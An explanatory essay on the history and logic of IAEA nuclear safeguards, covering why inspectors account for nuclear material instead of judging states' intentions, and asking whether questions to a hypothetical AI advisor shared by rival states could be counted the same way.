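# Material accountancy instead of purpose judgments in IAEA safeguards, and whether questions to a shared AI advisor could be counted the same way

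## What IAEA safeguards check and what a shared AI advisor would be

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it for weapons. These checks are called safeguards. *Treaty Verification*, a tutorial from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes safeguards as technical measures the IAEA uses to try to verify, independently of the state concerned, that nobody is misusing nuclear facilities or diverting nuclear material.

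Much of this work is measuring things and protecting the measurements. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Inspectors compare a state's declarations with what they find on site, and mostly do not try to establish what its government wants.

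States that shared a very capable AI system and wanted to limit it to civilian work would face a problem that nuclear inspectors know well, which is that purpose is hard to judge. Inspectors deal with this by accounting for nuclear material instead. It is unclear whether states could count questions to a shared AI system in the same way.

### Two uses for the same material

In safeguards, "nuclear material" means uranium, plutonium and thorium in the forms that safeguards agreements cover. Mined uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. These are isotopes, varieties of one element whose atoms differ in weight. Uranium-235 is useful because it readily sustains a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. The same reaction in the same nuclei runs at a steady rate in a reactor and multiplies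 for about a millionth of a second in a bomb. The difference comes from how concentrated the uranium-235 is and how engineers have arranged it.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium's two main isotopes behave alike chemically, so enrichment plants separate them by their small difference in weight, today mostly by spinning uranium in gas form in fast centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as high enriched uranium, and weapon designers prefer about 90%.

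Those percentages make the step from reactor fuel to weapon material look larger than it is. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238, and suppose that a plant could remove uranium-238 without losing any uranium-235. To reach 4%, it must remove 825 atoms, which leaves 7 in a total of 175. To reach 90%, it must remove only about 167 more. Real plants do lose some uranium-235, and engineers measure the effort differently, but by their measure too, a plant that has enriched uranium enough for a power reactor has done roughly two thirds of the work of enriching it for a bomb. At 60%, fewer than five of the original 993 uranium-238 atoms remain, which is why 60% material causes such alarm. The IAEA estimates that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% before the United States and Israel attacked it (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants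 access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, Reuters).

Plutonium can also be used in either reactors or weapons, but it is produced differently. It hardly occurs in nature. Reactors make it, whether or not their operators want it, when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and then decays in two steps into plutonium-239. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, until someone dissolves the fuel and chemically separates the plutonium, which is called reprocessing. Separated plutonium can then go into new fuel for power reactors, as it does in France, or into a weapon.

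The IAEA sorts nuclear material by the kind of work needed to make an explosive from it. Direct-use material needs no further enrichment and no transmutation, which is the conversion of one isotope or element into another inside a reactor. It includes high enriched uranium and nearly all plutonium, even plutonium still in spent fuel, which a weapon maker would first have to separate out. Indirect-use material is everything else, including natural uranium, depleted uranium, the low enriched uranium in power reactors, and thorium. A state would have to enrich or irradiate these materials to make a bomb from them. (The IAEA (2022) maintains a glossary of safeguards terms.) According to the Director General's report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 2025), separated plutonium and high enriched uranium are subject to higher detection goals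 and more verification effort than less sensitive material. The IAEA has also fixed the amount of each material that should cause concern, called a significant quantity.

Neither label describes the material's purpose. Some research reactors run on high enriched uranium, and a state with only natural uranium may be planning a weapons programme. The IAEA acknowledged this overlap at the start of its 1965 safeguards rules, which describe peaceful nuclear technology as "closely coupled" with the production of materials for weapons. NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the rules.

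### The treaty and the agency

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is a bargain built on that overlap. It recognises the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had set off a nuclear explosion before 1967. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises not to make or acquire nuclear explosives. It also promises to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, so that others need not take the first promise on trust. In exchange, the parties recognise its right to peaceful nuclear energy and agree to share technology for it, and the five nuclear-weapon states undertake to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The NPT Briefing Book's *Editorial Preface* (2026) counts 191 parties, including North Korea, whose withdrawal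 in 2003 remains legally contested. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined.

Governments approved the IAEA's Statute in October 1956, and the agency began work in 1957 as an autonomous organisation within the United Nations system. The NPT later gave it the much larger job of verifying the promises of nearly every country without nuclear weapons.

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state accepts IAEA checks on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, wherever on its territory the material is and whoever supplied it. The state keeps accounts of the material, reports them to the IAEA and admits inspectors to check them. The IAEA models these agreements on INFCIRC/153, a 1972 document whose wording matters a good deal to how the checks work. Countries without a comprehensive agreement have narrower ones. Those of India, Israel and Pakistan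 cover only specified material and facilities, and those of the five nuclear-weapon states cover some civilian sites that these states have volunteered.

Coverage is close to complete. The IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states in 2024, 182 of them with comprehensive agreements, according to its annual Safeguards Statement. North Korea is not among the 190 because the IAEA has had no inspectors there since 2009. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists four countries with no comprehensive agreement in force at the end of 2024: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan. South Sudan is not a party to the NPT. The number of states with comprehensive agreements did not rise in 2025, but Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026, as the EU (2026) noted in a statement to the IAEA's Board of Governors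 on the agency's implementation report for 2025. Those two additions bring the number to 184, and they fit the total of 192 states under safeguards of any kind that Madden (2026), an evaluator in the IAEA's safeguards department, gave in *Viewpoint* in July 2026. Equatorial Guinea appears to be the last non-nuclear-weapon party to the NPT without an agreement. The Board has approved a text for it, but an IAEA fact sheet from early 2026 still showed none concluded.

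These totals make the system look slightly stronger than it is. States with very little nuclear material can add a small quantities protocol to their agreement. The original version suspends both the state's duty to send an initial report on its material and the IAEA's right to verify anything in the country. Thirteen states still had that version in force in mid-2025, and the IAEA no longer draws any safeguards conclusion about them. A full agreement can also stop working in practice. Iran's remains in force, yet the EU noted "with grave concern" that the IAEA could reach no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had earlier declared at several facilities. By mid-2025, however, 138 states with comprehensive agreements had also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access.

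### Purpose judgments

A purpose judgment is a decision about whether an act is allowed, based on what the actor intends to do with the result. Suppose two states each hold ten tonnes of uranium enriched to 4%, from the same supplier and in the same kind of steel cylinder. One government plans to use it for power station fuel, while the other has secretly decided to enrich it further and build bombs. An inspector who weighs the cylinders and analyses a sample from each will record the same figures in both countries, because these measurements don't reveal what either government plans to do.

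To tell the two states apart at this stage, the inspector would need evidence of what each government has decided, such as minutes of meetings, budgets or a defector's testimony. Such evidence sometimes exists, but a government with something to hide will guard it. A government may also have no settled plan and only want to keep the choice open in case a neighbour becomes more threatening. Plans can also change after the inspection, so a judgment that was right in March can be wrong by October even if no uranium has moved.

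Purpose judgments can still be legitimate, and they are common. Criminal courts routinely decide on intent, and officials who license the export of sensitive machine tools ask what the buyer wants them for and refuse the licence if they do not believe the answer. But a court has powers to compel evidence that no international inspectorate has over a sovereign state, and an exporter can decline to sell. If an inspectorate told a government that it thought the government meant to build a bomb, but nothing was missing or out of place, it would have little evidence to show a third country that preferred to believe the denial.

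The IAEA nevertheless began with a rule of this kind. Its Statute, reprinted in NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), requires it to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance to further a military purpose. Its daily practice has since come to depend on other questions. In June 2026, when an interim accord between the United States and Iran raised the prospect of renewed inspections, the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told reporters in Japan that "Intentions are not enough." By Kelly's account, Grossi wanted inspectors to check first whether the IAEA's seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any of the material was missing. An inspector can answer both questions without judging what Iran's leaders want.

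### A shared advisor

Suppose several states, rivals in some respects, jointly own an AI advisor that answers questions better than any human expert in almost every field. It takes no actions of its own. A query is one question together with its answer. Each state wants the advisor's help with medicine, farming, energy and the like, but fears that another will use it to gain a military advantage. So they agree to ask it only civilian questions.

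No such shared advisor exists. It is a thought experiment, useful because it leaves out some complications. The owners all share one model, so none of them worries that a rival has a better one, and the AI does not act on its own. The remaining question is how the owners could tell whether they are all keeping to the rule.

Some requests to a shared AI advisor would be easy to classify. A request for a malaria vaccine is civilian, and a request for the best way to sink a particular navy's submarines is military. Many others would be harder. One government might ask which alloy would best resist cracking in a rotor that spins at very high speed. Makers of flywheels for storing electricity need to know that, and so do makers of centrifuges for enriching uranium. Another might ask how to get food, fuel and medical supplies for 50,000 people across a mountain range in ten days, with two bridges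 down. The plan could serve disaster relief after an earthquake or supply an army on the march, and the advisor's answer might be identical in both cases.

This is the same problem as with the two sets of cylinders. The owners can read every word of the query and still not know what it is for. They could require the asker to state a purpose, but a state that intended to break the rule would presumably be willing to lie about it. They could read the rule strictly and forbid any question whose answer might help an army, but that would rule out most of chemistry, engineering, weather forecasting and transport, which is a large part of what they built the advisor for. Or they could read it generously and allow any question with a plausible civilian use, but then a competent military planner would rarely have to do more than rephrase a question to get it answered.

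The word "civilian" is also awkward because it could refer to the purpose of a query when it is asked or to every later use of the answer. Suppose the relief agency asked about the mountain road in good faith, used the answer and filed it, and the defence ministry used the file two years later. Nobody would have broken a rule that covers only the purpose at the time of asking. If the rule covers every later use, no query can ever be finally cleared, and the other owners would have to track what happens to each answer for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

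Safeguards inspectors avoid much of the need to judge purposes because they can weigh nuclear material. The owners of a shared advisor might look for a substitute, such as the number of queries each state makes, the length of the answers or the amount of computing used to produce them. Someone could in principle record all of these without asking what a query was for. But the owners would need a measure that bears on what they fear, and one that is easy to record may not. Is there anything in the use of such an advisor that they could count, check against each other's declarations and limit, so that they no longer had to judge one another's purposes?

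## Why the test changed from military purpose to missing material

The IAEA's Statute of 1956 forbade a military purpose, and about fifteen years later governments agreed on a test of whether any material was missing. The wording changed over half a dozen documents, and for part of that time the IAEA applied both tests. Ten years before the Statute, American advisers had proposed forbidding the dangerous work itself.

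### Forbidding the operation

In early 1946, the US government asked a board of consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, how nations could jointly control atomic energy. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* because Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, chaired the committee that appointed them.

The consultants thought that work on atomic power and work on bombs were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". A country that promised only not to build a bomb could still do almost everything that leads up to one. Its neighbours would come to doubt its promise because they would have nothing else to rely on.

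The consultants first looked for a way to close that gap through inspection, but they concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not close it. Inspectors would have to know as much about the technology as the operators, who might be hiding a discovery that let them cheat. By one estimate, a single diffusion plant, an early kind of enrichment plant, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check individuals as well as accounts and instruments, and they would inevitably see industrial secrets.

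So the consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from nations. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, the enrichment plants and the large reactors, and license safer activities to national users. The consultants wrote that under this plan "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal", so anyone other than the Authority who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever the uranium was for.

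That rule avoids purpose judgments without relying mainly on measurement. A mine that should not exist is much easier to recognise than a lawful mine whose owner has unlawful plans. But the rule required states to hand whole industries to an international body, and the plan failed in negotiations at the United Nations. A Soviet proposal of 1947 also failed. Bertrand Goldschmidt, then scientific adviser to the French delegation, recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the Soviet proposal had closely resembled the later NPT.

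### Forbidding the purpose

The IAEA's Statute left nuclear industry under national control and regulated what states did with the help they received. Its ban on using that help to "further any military purpose" applied to material, equipment, facilities, services and information. The ban was so broad that a supplied reactor used only to light a naval base would arguably violate it.

The Statute also required accounting. Buechler (1983) quotes its clause on inspectors' access in *Objectives, Diversion of Nuclear Material, and the IAEA Safeguards System*, a lecture for an international training course. The clause requires inspectors to account for the supplied material and to determine whether the state is keeping its promise about military use. An inspector can do the first with a scale and a ledger, but the Statute gave no method for the second.

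The Statute also did not define "diversion", which later became the central term. It does use the word in Article XII, which, as printed in East Germany's law gazette (*Gesetzblatt GBl DDR Teil 2 1974 Seite 307*, 1974), lets the agency approve methods of chemical processing so that they do not lend themselves to "diversion of materials for military purposes". Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, a study of what "diversion" and "non-compliance" mean, is therefore not quite right to state that the Statute never refers to diversion.

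The IAEA's Board of Governors kept the Statute's test when it wrote detailed rules. A Board paper of April 1959, *The Relevance and Method of Application of Agency Safeguards*, starts from the question of whether assistance might further any military purpose. The first complete set of rules was INFCIRC/26, *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961). It defined diversion as a state's use of supplied materials, facilities or equipment "so as to further any military purpose", or in violation of any other condition in its agreement with the agency. The IAEA also had to approve each facility's design after determining, "in so far as it is able", whether the facility would further a military purpose.

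Yet INFCIRC/26 mostly required inspectors to do accounting. They were to audit records and verify amounts by measuring and sampling. If a state lost track of more material than was normal for a facility, it had 48 hours to notify the agency. Purpose was part of the definition and the review of designs, but the routine work already dealt with quantities.

The 1965 rules, known as INFCIRC/66, did not settle which of these mattered more. Carlson notes that they dropped the word "diversion" and referred to compliance with each agreement. Buechler found them no more specific than the Statute about what inspectors should conclude. The rules also covered equipment, facilities and information, so the IAEA had to judge case by case whether checking nuclear material was enough to safeguard them too.

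### From nuclear energy to nuclear material

The NPT of 1968 narrowed the forbidden purpose from any military use to nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosive devices. (INFCIRC/153 accordingly lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for a military use such as submarine propulsion, under an arrangement with the IAEA and a promise not to make explosives from it.)

Article III of the treaty also has an odd shift of terms. The stated aim of safeguards is to prevent the diversion of "nuclear energy" from peaceful uses, but the safeguards procedures apply to "source or special fissionable material", the treaty's term for nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh and sample this material, but they can't measure nuclear energy that way.

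This wording suited the states that had most to lose from inspection. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001), a doctoral thesis that draws on the negotiating records, traces much of it to Western Europe. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, already had its own inspectors. In October 1967 it set out four conditions for taking part in the treaty, including that control should apply to nuclear materials and not to facilities. West Germany pressed for checks on the flow of material at a limited number of agreed "strategic points", and the treaty's preamble endorsed that principle, although Ozga says no one had yet proved that the method worked.

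Ozga quotes Mason Willrich, an American safeguards expert, who wrote in 1968 that effective verification of the treaty's basic promises would require access to every place suspected of weapons work. Willrich thought many states would probably find such a treaty unacceptable.

The IAEA then had to turn Article III into a model agreement. Its Board set up a Safeguards Committee in April 1970. According to *The History of the Starting Point* (Vestergaard, 2016), representatives from about 50 states took part, and the committee met 82 times between June 1970 and March 1971. Several members described the work that year in the IAEA's Bulletin. In *Safeguards*, Ungerer (1971), West Germany's representative in Vienna, compared the task to squaring a circle. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company called the result "almost consistent, somewhat reasonable". He also admitted that delegates had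 sometimes agreed to a text without agreeing on what it meant, so it is risky to assume that every phrase reflects a single intention.

The IAEA secretariat's draft had the agency apply safeguards "with a view to prevent" diversion. Australia objected that only a state could prevent it. The final text has the agency apply safeguards "for the exclusive purpose of verifying" that material is not diverted. The change mattered a good deal because it let the agency confine itself to what had happened to the material, instead of having to worry about what a government might do next. Ozga regards the change as a demotion for the IAEA, and in a sense it was.

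### Paragraphs 28 and 29

The committee's text is INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Paragraph 28 states the objective of safeguards in one sentence, and nearly every phrase in that sentence settles a dispute.

The objective calls for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material. Inspectors must notice a diversion soon enough for other governments to react, but they do not have to stop it, and not every missing gram counts. In June 1970, the month the committee began its sessions, the Australian officials' *Briefing Background Paper for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* (1970) criticized the existing system for following even quite small quantities "for all time". It warned that extending this system to the world's growing nuclear industry could be very expensive and not very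 effective.

The objective covers only quantities "of nuclear material", and no longer the equipment, facilities and information that INFCIRC/66 also covered. The material must have left "peaceful nuclear activities", where the state keeps accounts of it and inspectors can therefore say what should be present.

The next phrase gives the forbidden destination, "the manufacture of nuclear weapons or of other nuclear explosive devices". The words "other nuclear explosive devices" settle an argument about purpose. In the 1960s some governments hoped to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering, and Ozga records that Brazil, India and West Germany defended the right of states without nuclear weapons to develop such devices. Canada, Sweden and the two superpowers, among others, replied that nobody could tell a peaceful nuclear explosive from a weapon. Their view prevailed, so a device counts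 as a nuclear explosive even if its builder intends only to dig a harbour with it.

The sentence then adds "or for purposes unknown", and ends with deterrence "by the risk of early detection". Imai explained that safeguards were meant to make diversion so unattractive that governments would not consider it, rather than to catch them in the act.

Paragraph 29 calls material accountancy "a safeguards measure of fundamental importance" and containment and surveillance (seals, cameras and the like) "important complementary measures". This ranking makes sense because an intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container, but not how much was in it to begin with. Paragraph 30 requires the IAEA to reach a technical conclusion for each material balance area, a defined area where everything that enters, leaves or stays is measured and recorded. The conclusion must state how much material is unaccounted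 for and how accurate that figure is, and it includes nothing about the government's intentions.

### What "purposes unknown" does

Inspectors might find only 30 kg of separated plutonium in a store that should hold 40 kg, and rule out measurement error. The missing 10 kg could be in a weapon, in a secret laboratory or with a buyer abroad. If the rule covered only diversion to explosives, the IAEA would have to show that the plutonium had gone into a weapon, and a government that had hidden it well could demand proof indefinitely.

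Buechler called the three words very important in practice because they mean the IAEA does not have to determine what anyone did with diverted material, and in particular whether it went into an explosive. Buechler added that safeguards do not aim to establish who was responsible either. Inspectors need only show that material is missing from where it should be and that nobody has accounted for it.

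Carlson similarly values the phrase for sparing the IAEA an unrealistic standard of proof, but warns that the Board cannot infer a diversion just because it does not know the purpose. Ten kilograms may be stuck in pipework, or a clerk may have entered the same delivery twice. If the state offers a reasonable explanation, the agency has to investigate it seriously. So a shortage is not automatically a violation, but the state has to explain it, and inspectors do not have to prove where the material went.

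Ozga reproduces the sentence without the "or" before "for purposes unknown". That phrase then seems to describe the explosive devices, and on that reading the IAEA would still have to find a device.

### The case for measuring instead of judging

The drafters and later commentators gave several reasons for this approach, and the reasons support it to different degrees.

The consultants started in 1946 from the premise that peaceful and military work look alike until a late stage. This is largely true of producing the material, as the arithmetic of enrichment shows. It is less true of the later steps, since few civilian laboratories need to shape plutonium metal or test the conventional explosives that would compress it. Ozga, however, found that for about thirty years the IAEA did not look for such work and was not encouraged to. The premise alone does not lead to accounting, since Lilienthal's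 board accepted it and concluded that nations should not do the dangerous work at all. By the late 1960s that remedy was no longer achievable. Switzerland and Japan led efforts to ensure that the NPT would not prohibit even the most sensitive steps in making and reprocessing fuel. If states could lawfully do everything short of building a bomb, inspectors needed a test that worked on lawful activities.

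No instrument measures intent, but governments still infer one another's intentions all the time. The trouble is that their evidence may come from a rival. The committee considered letting the IAEA use information from all sources about the quantity and location of a state's nuclear material. Australia's delegate, in a statement that Ozga quotes, asked the others to picture two states whose relations were getting worse. One of them might supply "information" that the other was hoarding weapons-grade material, and the agency would find itself starting something close to a police investigation. The committee dismissed the idea. An inspector's own measurement does not depend on a rival's word, and this is a better argument for measuring than the claim that intentions are unknowable. But excluding rivals' information also meant losing information that might have been true.

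Inspectors can rarely prove weapon use. Carlson thinks it unlikely that they would ever find a nuclear weapon in a country with a comprehensive agreement, and more likely that they would find only indications of weapons-related work. This seems right, and even if they did find a weapon, the detection would not be timely. But the point is about how much the IAEA should have to prove, and accounting is only one way to lower that burden. Another is paragraph 19, which lets the Board act when the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion.

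The best documented historical reason for the change is that industrial states wanted inspections kept narrow. Ungerer listed the guarantees against "undue interference" that they had obtained. Inspectors would normally go only to agreed strategic points, and the agreement would cap the total inspection effort. The state would provide only the minimum information, the IAEA would keep commercial secrets, and no inspector could take up a post without the state's consent. The concern was not only Western, as I. P. Morokhov, the Soviet member of the Board, praised the same protections in the same issue.

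Imai described how accounting helps protect secrets. Inspectors divide the fuel cycle into blocks and evaluate the flow of material statistically, without disrupting normal work or exposing proprietary information inside each block. A fuel manufacturer can show that the uranium leaving the plant matches the uranium that entered without revealing how it makes the fuel. But an inquiry into purposes would have to examine plans, customers and the careers of individual scientists, much as the consultants had feared in 1946.

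However, none of this is evidence that accounting catches cheats. States may favour a method because it respects their secrets or because it is weak, and outsiders can't tell which. Ozga argues that the wish to protect industry left the IAEA with too little knowledge and too little freedom to act. The agency's staff protested when the United States endorsed the material balance approach, and the Americans answered that the IAEA existed to serve its member states, not itself. Within the committee, Australia, which had done much to narrow the agency's task, remarked that physical security would be a more direct approach than information from material balances, which might be misleading.

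The last argument is about equal treatment. Imai wanted procedures that were "objective, scientific and uniformly applied", and the Australian brief asked for safeguards that were uniform and non-discriminatory. Opinions about a government's motives tend to follow alliances, but the weight of its plutonium does not depend on who its allies are. The Soviet Union had made a related complaint when it dismissed Euratom's inspections of its own members as self-inspection.

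Common criteria only partly ensure that states are treated equally. The NPT exempts the five nuclear-weapon states from the duty to accept safeguards, and Ungerer thought that fears of discrimination would disappear entirely only once peaceful nuclear material in those countries was under adequate safeguards too. Even among the other states, the number and intensity of inspections would depend on factors such as the efficiency of the national accounting system and the state's interdependence with others, neither of which can be determined by weighing material.

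A purpose is hard to see, measure and prove, which is a reason not to ask inspectors to judge it. But the nuclear negotiators still needed something better for inspectors to examine. The negotiators were lucky that a nuclear bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh.

### Whether purpose ever left the rule

A serious objection to this whole account is that paragraph 28 still refers to diversion to nuclear explosives, which is a forbidden use, and to "purposes" unknown. Carlson defines diversion as the use of nuclear material for a prohibited purpose when it is subject to a commitment to peaceful use. On this reading, a state could divert material without moving it, by starting to use it for a weapon where it stands. Carlson takes "purpose" in its dictionary sense of a reason or intention, and concludes that nobody has to argue about whether a state is already putting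 the material to a forbidden use, and that the IAEA may judge the intended use from the available facts.

The NPT's negotiating record gives this some support. According to Ozga, it indicates that the treaty prohibits building and testing a prototype explosive if the intention is to make nuclear weapons. Ozga adds that a state such as Japan could therefore declare that research short of producing an actual device was allowed. Even an exact material balance would not resolve that kind of disagreement.

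The NPT forbids a use of nuclear material, as the objection says, but under INFCIRC/153 inspectors can look for a missing quantity instead. Similarly, the law of theft usually requires a dishonest intention, but a shop manager who counts the till at closing time only finds out whether money is missing. A court may have to decide later whether someone stole it. The phrase "purposes unknown" connects the treaty's ban to the inspectors' measurements by letting a shortage matter before anyone has established how the material was used.

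The same distinction explains a disagreement over how to define diversion. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary described diversion under these agreements as "the undeclared removal of declared nuclear material from a safeguarded facility". Carlson considers that too narrow. It does not cover everything states have promised not to do, but it describes fairly accurately what material accountancy can reveal, because accounts can only show the loss of material that was entered in them.

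Material that a state never declared is therefore the hard case, and the committee's records contain support for both including and excluding it. Italy's governor said he could not conceive of the agency having to concern itself with material that a state had not placed on its own inventory. The text itself, however, refers to "all" source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Americans who had recently served as IAEA inspectors said publicly that their role had been limited to verifying declared material. According to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997), such statements prompted a detailed review of the negotiating history to establish what the drafters had intended. The review, completed in 1984, supported the reading that includes undeclared material, but the US government kept it classified until 1996. The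 IAEA reaffirmed that reading in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme.

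## How much material matters and how quickly its loss must be detected

INFCIRC/153 makes "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" the aim of safeguards, but gives no figure for either term. Inspectors need both figures to plan visits. An inspector at a plutonium store must know how large a loss would matter to decide how many containers to check, and how soon a loss must be detected to decide whether to return next month or next year.

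The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), made up of technical experts who advise the IAEA, had the task of finding the numbers. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group worked on the problem for several years and decided that four things needed a number. The significant quantity is the amount whose loss inspectors should be able to detect, and the detection time is how long they may take. The detection probability is the chance that they notice such a loss, and the false alarm probability is the chance that they report one that never happened. Raising the detection probability tends to raise the false alarm probability too, since an inspector who treats every small discrepancy as a theft will miss few thefts but accuse many honest operators.

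In 1977, SAGSI sent its estimates to the IAEA's director of safeguards as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on that basis. The amounts for plutonium and high enriched uranium have lasted longer than that description suggested, and they were not new in 1977. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) notes that the IAEA cites a 1967 United Nations document as their source.

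### Significant quantities

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of a nuclear material with which the IAEA cannot rule out the making of one explosive device. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives these values:

| Material | Significant quantity | What inspectors count |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg | All the plutonium |
| Uranium-233, which reactors make from thorium | 8 kg | The uranium-233 |
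| High enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg | Only the uranium-235 |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium | Only the uranium-235, or the whole weight if natural or depleted |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | All the thorium |

These amounts include the material that is unavoidably left in equipment and scrap when a state turns reactor fuel or plutonium oxide into shaped metal. The IAEA's definition gives no separate number for these losses. As a rough guide, the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki reportedly contained 6.1 kg of plutonium, so a state that started with the IAEA's amount could lose almost 2 kg and still have enough to copy it.

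A significant quantity also differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount of a material that can sustain a chain reaction. The critical mass depends on the material's purity, shape, density and surroundings. The IAEA needs a figure that inspectors can apply without knowing anything about a bomb's design.

The uranium figures count only uranium-235, so converting them to a total weight of uranium means dividing by the enrichment. At 60% enrichment, 25 kg of uranium-235 corresponds to 25 ÷ 0.60, or about 41.7 kg, of uranium. The 440.9 kg that Iran held at that level before the attacks is therefore more than ten significant quantities. The equivalent weight is 27.8 kg at 90% enrichment and 125 kg at 20%. Writers often skip this conversion. Rauf (2026), for example, gives the threshold as 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, which is nearly right at 93% enrichment, but the same shorthand would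 be wrong by a factor of five at 20%.

The two states that each held ten tonnes of uranium enriched to 4% would have 400 kg of uranium-235 apiece. That is a little over five significant quantities, because one significant quantity of low enriched uranium contains 75 kg of uranium-235.

The tripling at the 20% line means that nearly identical material can be counted very differently. Three hundred kilograms of uranium at 19.9% enrichment contains 59.7 kg of uranium-235 and counts as four fifths of a significant quantity, while the same weight at 20% contains 60 kg and counts as 2.4 significant quantities. The critical mass rises smoothly as enrichment falls, with no jump at 20%. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) puts it at 28 kg for uranium at 90% and about 400 kg for uranium at 20%, with the same neutron reflector around both. Those masses contain about 25 kg and 80 kg of uranium-235, so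 the 25 kg threshold suits weapon-grade uranium and is cautious for uranium just above 20%.

The IAEA has another measure, the effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so it does not jump at 20%. A hundred kilograms of uranium at 20% is only four effective kilograms, although it contains four fifths of a significant quantity.

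### Conversion times and deadlines

How quickly inspectors need to detect a loss depends on how quickly someone could make a weapon from the missing material. The IAEA estimates this as the conversion time, the time needed to turn a given material into the metal parts of a nuclear explosive. Plutonium metal needs only shaping, while spent fuel needs reprocessing first and low enriched uranium needs more enrichment.

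In 1983 Buechler was teaching a coarse version of the scale, which ran from "days to weeks" for the most sensitive materials to "up to one year" for natural and low enriched uranium. The table below gives the conversion times from the 2022 glossary and the timeliness goals listed in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020). Timeliness goals are the target times within which the IAEA should detect the loss of a significant quantity.

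| Form of the material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides or other compounds, in unused mixed fuel, or in scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

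The conversion times rest on pessimistic assumptions. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built every plant it needs and has rehearsed the work, for instance by making dummy parts from substitute materials. It also assumes the state has made, assembled and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the device. The conversion times exclude only moving the material to the workshop and assembling the device at the end.

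Few governments can be close to that position, but the IAEA did not want to decide which ones were. Between 1988 and 1995 it drew up the Safeguards Criteria, a standard set of inspection activities for each type of facility. The Criteria assumed that any state might be able to convert diverted material, whatever else the IAEA knew about that state. Two identical plutonium stores therefore got the same deadline whichever governments owned them.

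The IAEA may make an exception and allow itself more time when it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, because a state without hidden plants would take longer to convert any material it diverted. The deadline then depends partly on a judgment about the state.

### One large removal or many small ones

A state could take a significant quantity all at once or a little at a time, and a check that suits one case can easily miss the other. The IAEA calls the first abrupt diversion and the second protracted diversion. (A single removal of less than a significant quantity may also count as abrupt if it is a large part of what the state has declared.)

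If someone at a plant that processes plutonium takes 22 grams a day, after a year they have 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. An inspector who came after one month would find about 670 grams missing, which might well fall within ordinary measurement error. Slow removal is more likely to show up in the material balance, which most plants do about once a year. The operator measures everything in the area and compares the result with the books. A yearly balance is tolerable for slow removal because the thief does not have a full significant quantity until the year is nearly over.

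A year between inventories is far too long to wait to detect a single theft. Someone who took 8 kg of plutonium metal the day after the annual inventory would have almost a year before the next one, and the IAEA estimates that they would need only seven to ten days to make it into weapon components. So inspectors come back between inventories, at intervals based on the timeliness goal. These visits can be quicker because inspectors are looking for a large loss. If a store holds plutonium in 2 kg cans, a thief has to take four of them to get 8 kg, and an inspector who counts the cans and tests whether they still contain plutonium has a good chance of noticing. Seals and cameras are especially useful for these checks. Buechler thought that only strict containment and surveillance could detect a loss immediately, and that inventories and balances could detect it only later.

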